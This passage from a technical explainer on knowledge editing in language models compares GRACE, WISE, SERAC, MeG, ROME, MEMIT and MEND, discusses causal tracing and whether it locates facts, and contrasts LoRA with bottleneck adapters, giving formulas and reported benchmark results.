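|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sri Lanka has its capital in" | 0.52 | Colombo (wrong) | Kotte | Kotte |
| "The largest city in Sri Lanka is" | 0.58 | Colombo | Colombo | Kotte (wrong) |

With a radius of 0.50, the paraphrase is just outside, and the user gets the old answer with no sign of a correction. At 0.55 it is just inside, and the user gets "Kotte". The stored value either replaces the layer's output or does nothing. At 0.60 the radius also covers the question about the largest city, and a correct answer becomes wrong. A larger radius therefore increases generality but reduces locality. If the question about the largest city had been closer to the key than the paraphrase, no radius would have worked for both.

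Suppose someone then corrects the wrong answer about the largest city. The new hidden state is 0.58 from the old key and the two have different correct answers, so GRACE gives both keys a radius of half that distance, 0.29. The paraphrase, which is 0.52 from the first key, is outside that key's radius again, so the model goes back to answering "Colombo".

Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the default radius on T5. With a small radius of 0.1, the model kept the most accuracy on its original task, but the codebook grew to 547 keys, and only 60% of unseen rewordings fell within a key's radius. Larger radii covered more rewordings with fewer keys, but the model lost more accuracy on the original questions. Middle layers also generalised better than the earliest and latest ones, probably because they put different wordings of a question closer together.

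### Why paraphrases miss the stored keys

GRACE has generalised much less well on larger models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE. After one edit, its generality was 0.36, the same as the unedited model's score on the dataset. After 1,000 edits, it was 0.08.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues followed 15 consecutive edits and saw the radii shrink exponentially as GRACE split one entry after another. Starting with a larger radius, even 500, didn't help. They also argue that the hidden state at LLaMA's last token captures a question's meaning poorly, because LLaMA, like GPT, is a decoder-only model. GRACE generalised better in T5, which has an encoder that processes the whole question before the model starts to answer. These explanations may be incomplete. A paraphrase that misses every key gets the original model's answer, so misses alone should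 leave the score near 0.36.

Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, found a similar decline. On LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE got 38% of ZsRE paraphrases right when they reset the model after each batch of 30 edits, but 0.09% when they let 1,000 edits accumulate. Its locality stayed above 98% in both cases.

One response is to change what the gate compares. *HoReN* (2026) keeps a codebook but shifts each query toward the stored keys before looking for a match, which should bring paraphrases within range. MEMoE, Wang and Li's own method, adds several small blocks beside a feed-forward layer and chooses among them partly by the named entities in the prompt, such as "United States". Different wordings of a question usually mention the same entities. After 1,000 edits, MEMoE got 43% of the paraphrases right, but its reliability was 70%, compared with 90% for GRACE.

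### Training a gate on examples

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which, unlike GRACE, trains its gate on examples of what an edit should and shouldn't affect. SERAC stores each edit as text. Its gate is a small network, the scope classifier, that estimates the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, SERAC passes the prompt and that edit to a second network, the counterfactual model, which has learned to answer as if the edit were true. Otherwise the original model answers. For a prompt in scope, the next-token distribution therefore comes entirely from a different model, which was much smaller than the original in the paper's question-answering tests.

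With 10 edits in place, SERAC gave the desired answer to 98.6% of in-scope questions and changed its answers to 0.9% of the others. On a harder set that included questions whose answers followed from an edit, it got 91.3% right. Because the classifier that acts as the gate is separate from the counterfactual model that answers, Mitchell and colleagues could measure each one's errors. On the hard in-scope questions, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time and the classifier only 85.5%. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly rejected 70.6% of claims that resembled an edit but weren't affected by it. Such a claim might differ from the edit only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000.

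WISE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains a gate without adding a separate classifier. It copies the value matrix $W_v$ of one feed-forward layer and makes all edits in the copy, $W_v'$, leaving the original untouched. For each prompt it computes

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a(x)\,(W_v' - W_v) \rVert$$

where $a(x)$ contains the layer's slot coefficients. $\Delta$ is the size of the difference between the copy's output and the original's. If it exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy, and otherwise it uses the original matrix.

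The copy has to learn both the new answers and when to apply them. Training therefore adds a second loss to the usual loss on the new answer. This second loss pushes $\Delta$ below 5 on unrelated prompts and above 20 on edited ones, with a gap of at least 10 between them. WISE sets the threshold to the smallest $\Delta$ recorded for any edit so far, so the threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, which makes the gate more permissive.

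Many edits to the same matrix can overwrite one another. To limit this, WISE by default divides the edits into two groups and trains a separate version of the copy on each. A random mask restricts each group's changes to 20% of the matrix, so the two groups share about 4% of its entries. WISE then merges the versions by discarding the smallest changes, choosing the dominant direction of change for each entry, and averaging the changes that agree with it. In a test with 100 edits, reliability was 0.85 with this merge and 0.63 with a plain average. Some overlap seems to help, since with five groups and 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.73 when the masks overlapped and 0.64 when they didn't.

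The table compares GRACE and WISE on LLaMA-2-7B and ZsRE.

| Edits in sequence | GRACE: reliability / generality / locality | WISE: reliability / generality / locality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues say that earlier methods cannot achieve reliability, generality and locality together over many edits, a problem they call the "impossible triangle", and that WISE overcomes it. WISE does balance the three better, but after 1,000 edits it gave the wrong answer to nearly a quarter of the prompts it had been corrected on. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested 10,000 edits from CounterFact and reported generality of 43% for WISE and 16% for GRACE.

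The trade-off also appears in WISE. When Wang and colleagues removed the loss that trains the gate, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72, but reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generality from 0.72 to 0.79. Another version of WISE keeps several copies and uses the one with the largest $\Delta$. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right copy about 60% of the time. Training each new copy to stay inactive on some earlier edits raised its accuracy to nearly 88%.

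The perfect locality scores are less impressive than they look because ZsRE takes its unrelated prompts from another dataset, so a gate can score well just by distinguishing the two datasets. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) also urges caution about measured improvements in gates, because its experiments with increasingly careful gates produced statistically significant gains that, on further study, "were not what they appeared to be".

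### Generating a neuron for each query

GRACE's codebook grows with the number of edits, and WISE has to fit more and more edits into the same matrix. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*. Their method, MeG, adds a single neuron (the same thing as a memory slot) to one feed-forward layer and generates new weights for it with each query.

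To prepare MeG, Wan and colleagues first train a separate neuron for each fact while the language model stays frozen. They then train a diffusion model to produce the right neuron from a numerical representation of the question. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The representation comes from a BERT encoder that was given extra training to bring paraphrases closer together. On GPT-J with 1,024 CounterFact edits, this extra training raised generality from 18% to 85%.

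The gate is a small classifier. Wan and colleagues give every edited question a random label from 0 to 9 and train the classifier to memorise the labels. For a question it has memorised, the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label, so the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) is close to zero. The entropy tends to be slightly higher for a paraphrase and much higher for an unrelated question. If the entropy is below a threshold, usually 0.1, the diffusion model generates a neuron. Otherwise the neuron's weights are all zero, and the original model answers. Unlike the gates in SERAC and WISE, this one needs no examples of unrelated questions.

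After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, MeG had a reliability of 99%, a generality of 61% and a locality of 85%. The runner-up, a hypernetwork called MALMEN that edits existing weights, scored 87%, 58% and 45%. On CounterFact, which was harder, MeG's generality was 46% and its locality 61%. In a smaller test on questions that combine several edited facts, MeG got 41% right and MALMEN 6%. However, Wan and colleagues had trained the encoder for this test on about 2,000 similar examples, which taught it to place such questions near the facts they depend on.

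The diffusion model stores the 10,000 facts, not the single neuron it generates for each query. Preparing the diffusion model for Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, took nearly 13 hours on four graphics cards, while generating a neuron takes about 0.03 seconds per query. Wan and colleagues made all the edits in one batch, so facts that arrived later would presumably require more training.

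They also measured how the gate's threshold affects Phi-2 after 1,024 ZsRE edits. Reliability was above 99% at every setting.

| Entropy threshold | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.10 | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| 0.20 | 81.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.30 | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| No gate | 83.5% | 53.8% |

Raising the threshold has the same effect as enlarging a GRACE radius, but here a strict gate reduces generality only slightly. Going from no gate to a threshold of 0.10 raises locality by about 36 points and lowers generality by 3. Most paraphrases have much lower entropy than most unrelated questions, so few of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

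The gate worked less well on GPT-J with 1,024 CounterFact edits, where locality was only 45%. Wan and colleagues raised locality to 87% by also training the diffusion model to output zeros for a set of unrelated questions. This lowered generality from 82% to 75%, and the method no longer had the advantage of training without unrelated questions.

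## How does editing existing weights rewrite a fact?

An added module stores a correction in new parameters and has a gate that limits which inputs it affects. A weight edit changes numbers that the model uses on every input, with no gate to limit the effect, so it has to change the model's predictions about one fact a lot and its other predictions very little.

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the best-known method for editing a fact, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They designed it for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. ROME changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. They chose the layer using an experiment called causal tracing.

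### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that matter most to that answer by running the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
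3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The probability recovered in the third run is the indirect effect of the restored state. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states carry the information.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half the loss. The importance of this location was a new finding. Restoring states in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but this was expected because the model computes its prediction from those states.

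Meng and colleagues compared feed-forward layers with attention blocks by restoring the outputs of only one kind. Restoring one block at a time made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored a clean hidden state while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, which means that those states had their effect through the feed-forward layers above them.

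From this they proposed that middle feed-forward layers add a subject's attributes to the hidden state at the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies those attributes to the end of the prompt. Some facts don't fit this pattern because the decisive token comes earlier in the name. It was "Windows" in a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" in one about Mitsubishi Electric.

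### ROME: one fact in one matrix

In the earlier formula, a feed-forward layer's output is a sum of value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $m_i$. If a vector $k$ holds the coefficients and a matrix $W$ has the value vectors as its columns, the output is $Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which $k$ is the key and $Wk$ is the value. Here, "key" means the whole pattern of coefficients that an input produces, whereas a memory slot's key is a fixed vector that the layer compares with the hidden state.

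Suppose someone wants GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Sri Lanka is" with "Kotte". ROME first finds the key $k_*$ that represents the subject. It runs the model on several texts that each start with a short random opening and end in "Sri Lanka". It then averages the coefficients in layer 18 at the last token of the name, which makes the key depend less on the text before it.

Next comes the value $v_*$, the output that layer 18 would have to produce at that token for the model to answer "Kotte". No formula gives this directly, because the output passes through nearly 30 more layers before it affects the logits. ROME keeps all the weights fixed, puts a free vector $z$ in place of the layer's output, and adjusts $z$ by up to 20 steps of gradient descent to minimise

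$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P$ is the original model's next-token distribution, and $P_z$ is the distribution with $z$ in place. $x_j$ is one of $N$ random openings, $p$ is the prompt and $o_*$ is the new answer. The first term makes "Kotte" probable. The second term penalises changes in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "Sri Lanka is a", so that the model still treats Sri Lanka as a country. The best $z$ becomes $v_*$.

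The last step changes $W$ to a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing contents least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME minimises the squared error $\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2$ on the condition that $W'k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

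The vector $\Lambda$ points from the old value to the new one and is scaled so that $W'k_*$ equals $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. A column vector times a row vector is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

ROME assumes that, after training, $W$ is the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, so $WC = VK^\top$. Requiring $W'k_* = v_*$ adds one term, giving $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The values $V$ that training stored are unknown, but they cancel in the subtraction. The keys $K$ are also unknown, but the formula needs only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from 100,000 keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text. The overall scale of $C$ cancels too, so the estimate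 only has to be proportional to $C$.

The same formula shows what the edit does to any other key $k$. With $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the wanted change, the layer's output on $k$ changes by

$$W'k - Wk = r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

### The same correction as an edit and as an added slot

Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 numbers, but keys with two numbers are enough to compare an edit with an added slot. Let $k_* = (1, 0)$ be the key for the edited fact and $(0.6, 0.8)$ the key for an unrelated one. Suppose that $C$ is the identity matrix, so that text uses all directions equally. The fraction in the last formula is then the dot product of the two keys, which is 0.6. The edit adds $r$ to the output for the edited fact and $0.6r$ to the output for the unrelated one.

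We can instead leave $W$ unchanged and add a memory slot with key $k_*$, a bias of −0.8 and the value $5r$. Its activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. (A real slot compares its key with the hidden state entering the layer, but in this example both methods act on the same two-number vectors.) For the edited fact, the coefficient is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the slot adds $0.2 \times 5r = r$. For the unrelated fact, $0.6 - 0.8$ is negative, so the slot adds nothing.

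| Key | Dot product with $k_*$ | Edit adds | Slot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 1 | $r$ | $r$ |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | $0.96r$ | $0.8r$ |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | $0.8r$ | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the unrelated fact | 0.6 | $0.6r$ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear edit acts on every input in proportion to the input's overlap with the edited key, while a slot acts only above its threshold. If the key (0.8, 0.6) belonged to a paraphrase, the edit would be better because it delivers most of the change and the slot delivers none. If the key belonged to another country, the slot would be better because it would leave that unrelated fact unchanged. The harm that $0.6r$ does to the unrelated fact depends on how large a lead its right answer had before the edit.

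ROME uses $C$ to limit this leakage. Suppose that ordinary text uses the direction of the unrelated key ten times as strongly as the direction at right angles to it. With that $C$, the formula adds only $0.09r$ to the unrelated fact, while the edited fact still gets exactly $r$. But some of the interference moves to the key (0, 1), which the edit didn't affect when $C$ was the identity and which now gets $-0.64r$. The formula minimises the total error over typical text, so this change is worthwhile if few texts produce such a key. It doesn't guarantee a small error for any single fact, and a fact that rarely comes up counts for very little in $C$. The edit also remains linear, so $C$ can reduce its effect on common keys but can't set a threshold below which it has no effect.

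### ROME's results

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on ZsRE, making one edit at a time. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%.

ZsRE's unrelated questions are an easy test of locality, so Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that each come with prompts about neighbouring subjects. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the test checks whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. The scores compare the probabilities of only two answers. An edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the true one, and a neighbour passes if its true answer is still more probable than the new one.

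| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After the edits, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the true one on the edited prompts. The gap was 62.7 points on paraphrases, so the edits carried over to new wordings, but their effect was considerably weaker.

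ROME's edits also carried over to longer text. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician". It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from the capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

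One ROME edit took about two seconds on an A6000 graphics card. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. They said it was not a practical way to update a model because it inserts one fact at a time.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, puts old and new facts into one least-squares problem. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of $R$ are the changes wanted for each, the update to a layer's matrix is

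$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ corresponds to $C$ in ROME. It is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of the old contents relative to the new facts. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for leakage between new facts that have similar keys. ROME's $C$ stays the same from one edit to the next, so its formula does not protect facts inserted by earlier edits.

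The other difference is that MEMIT doesn't have to reach the target exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, which is to preserve old pairs and memorise new ones. In this description, memorisation is a strict constraint in ROME but one more squared error to minimise in MEMIT. In the two-number example, with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT would add $0.5r$ to the edited fact and $0.3r$ to the unrelated one, so it would make only part of the edit but change the unrelated fact less than ROME would.

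Spreading the edit over several layers makes up most of the shortfall. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the last subject token. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, runs the model again, and measures the remaining gap. It edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that gap, and continues in this way up to layer 8, which it edits to supply all that is left. Each matrix changes less than it would if it held the whole edit.

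The table shows the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's three scores of about 50% are what one would get by choosing between the two answers at random. It had worked well up to 10 edits but was already getting worse at 32. MEND scored well on neighbours only because its edits had almost no effect. Fine-tuning made the model's output extremely repetitive, despite its respectable scores. Text from the model edited with MEMIT was about as varied as before. However, MEMIT's ten-point loss on neighbours is real damage, and the loss was similar on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where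 the score fell from 81.6% to 70.8%.

On ZsRE, where the new answer has to be the model's top choice, a model given 10,000 edits with MEMIT answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases correctly. ROME still generalised better for small numbers of edits, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's strict condition. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, or 2.7 seconds each. Meng and colleagues call their code naive because it searches for the target vectors one at a time instead of in batches.

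### MEND: learning to turn a gradient into an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, a method that trains a separate editor network to produce the weight change. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to correct one mistake. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is a product $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A fine-tuning step subtracts a multiple of this product, so it also changes the outputs for other inputs in proportion to their overlap with $u$, just as the edit did when $C$ was the identity. MEND feeds $u$ and $\delta$ into the editor, which returns altered versions $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The new matrix is $W - \alpha\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^\top$, with a learned step size $\alpha$, and over several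 tokens the products add up. The editor can be small because it works with the two vectors instead of the full gradient. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, that means 20,000 input numbers instead of 100 million. The editor is trained on many example edits with two losses. One decreases as the new answer becomes more probable after a rewording of the edited prompt, and the other is the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions on an unrelated prompt. MEND therefore learns from examples how to limit the effect on other inputs, which $C$ is meant to do in ROME. Training takes up to a day on one graphics card, and each edit then takes a fraction of a second, but the editor fails under repeated edits, as in the BART tests described earlier.

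### Does causal tracing find the right layer to edit?

Averaged over many facts, ROME's results appeared to confirm the tracing results. Its edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the middle of the region that tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact and found no connection between them.

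"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing to estimate which layers store 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME's edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed more strongly at that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and for most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

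The second comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it sounds. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But they also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and several different tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

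Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the running sum. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters. Still, their explanation is close to a conjecture by Meng and colleagues in the ROME paper that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. The results are evidence against using tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues note that the results don't show tracing is wrong about where information is present as the model runs, and they credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token.

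Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the inference that a model stores something at the place where an edit succeeds. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, whose attention blocks contain 1,024 smaller units called heads. An earlier method had identified 16 heads as encoding truthfulness, and a simple intervention worked far better on those than on random heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible intervention, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own. Truthfulness is a broad tendency and may be easier to influence from anywhere in the model than a single fact is, so this result doesn't transfer directly to ROME. Still, an edit's success at a chosen site is weak evidence of storage there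 unless someone has tried equally hard at other sites.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the critics on the choice of layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can change the traced layer. Tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and to layers 18 and 14 for two prompts linking the Space Needle to Seattle. These are only a few examples, but ROME needs a single layer, and the results give no reason to prefer one of the traced layers over another.

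In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much editing improves when the layer is chosen separately for each fact. They used a variant of ROME to edit every fact at every layer of three models. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the success rate was 100% using each fact's best layer and 98.7% using the best single layer for all facts. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographies, at 89.0% and 82.6%. The best layers differed between models but not much between datasets, so a developer could find a good layer for a model by testing a small sample of edits.

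To avoid even that, they score each layer by how closely the gradients for the old and new answers align. Layers chosen this way usually beat those chosen by tracing, but on GPT-2 XL the average gain in their overall score was only about 2%. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, so it gives some information about where a given model is easiest to edit, though little about individual facts.

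Tracing has been more reliable for choosing which token to edit than for choosing which layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applied it to models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often out of order. The last token of the subject's name was the strongest early site, and MEMIT edits worked best there, although these models can use the whole prompt at any position and so gave no obvious reason for that token to be special. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, and Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also optimises a target vector at the last subject token and then solves for the parameters that produce it, but it writes the result into a memory table and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged.

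## Is a LoRA adapter an addition or an edit?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the leading way to fine-tune a language model without training all of its weights, can be either an addition or an edit. A developer can keep its new parameters in a separate file, leaving the original weights unchanged as GRACE does, or merge them into those weights, overwriting them as ROME does. Bottleneck adapters, an older design, have to stay separate.

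### Bottleneck adapters

A bottleneck adapter is a small network that squeezes the hidden state down to a few numbers and then expands it again. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025), in *Neutral Residues*, describe the original version for language models, which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2019. Each transformer layer gets one adapter after its attention block and another after its feed-forward layer, and training changes only the adapters. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ numbers and a bottleneck of width $r$, an adapter computes

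$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ has $r$ rows, $W_{\text{up}}$ has $r$ columns, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. $W_{\text{up}}$ starts at or near zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

The added term has the same form as a feed-forward layer with $r$ memory slots, where the rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ are the keys and the columns of $W_{\text{up}}$ are the values. CaliNet's block is in effect a bottleneck adapter placed beside one layer and trained on facts.

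Without $\sigma$, the product $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$ would be a single matrix, which a developer could combine with the model's own weights. This isn't possible with $\sigma$ because it is non-linear. ReLU, for example, maps 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, but a matrix that maps an input to 1 must map the negative of that input to −1.

### LoRA and the option of merging

LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves out the non-linear function. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it trains a matrix $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and a matrix $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the model uses

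$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random values, so an untrained adapter adds nothing. The adapter has $r(m+n)$ trainable numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, this gives the following adapter sizes.

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the matrix's size |
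|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

During training, the program computes $Wx$ for an input $x$ and adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. Afterward, a developer can multiply $B$ by $A$, add the scaled result to $W$ and discard both small matrices. Take a rank-one example with $\alpha = 1$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

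For the input $(1, 2)$, the original matrix gives $(7, 11)$ and the adapter adds $(-1, -2)$, for a total of $(6, 9)$. The merged matrix gives the same output directly. Merging changes all four weights, and merging a rank-16 adapter would likewise change nearly all of the 16.8 million weights in the larger matrix.

A LoRA adapter is an addition until someone merges it into the existing weights, when it becomes a dense edit to them. Merging doesn't change the next-token distribution, apart from rounding. Added-parameter methods and weight edits differ in which numbers training adjusts and whether those numbers stay separate from the original weights, but the finished models can compute the same function.

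A developer can also turn an edit into an addition. ROME's update, $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, has the same form as a rank-one $BA$, so a developer could leave the original matrix unchanged and distribute the edit as an adapter. The main difference is that ROME calculates its row vector with a formula, while LoRA learns both vectors from examples. Even full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, becomes a removable addition if the developer stores the difference between the new and old weights, though that file is as large as the model.

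Like ROME's edits, LoRA's update is linear and has no threshold. A rank-16 adapter leaves its matrix's output unchanged only if the input is orthogonal to all 16 rows of $A$, which is unlikely for a real hidden state.

### New directions in the weights

Researchers have disputed how the low-rank restriction affects the rest of a model's knowledge since *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Its experiments trained Llama-2-7B on either code or mathematics, then tested it on unrelated common-sense and science questions. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model scored 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with a rank-256 adapter. After training on mathematics, the two methods differed by less than one point.

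Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights themselves. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the amount of the direction $v_i$ in the input, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest output directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original. After full fine-tuning, nearly every one closely matched an original direction. LoRA often introduced strong directions that resembled none of the original ones, meaning their cosine similarity with every original direction was below a chosen threshold. The researchers call these intruder dimensions.

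A vector can differ from all the original directions even when those directions span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Llama-2-7B had intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, which makes sense because at that rank LoRA trains as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains.

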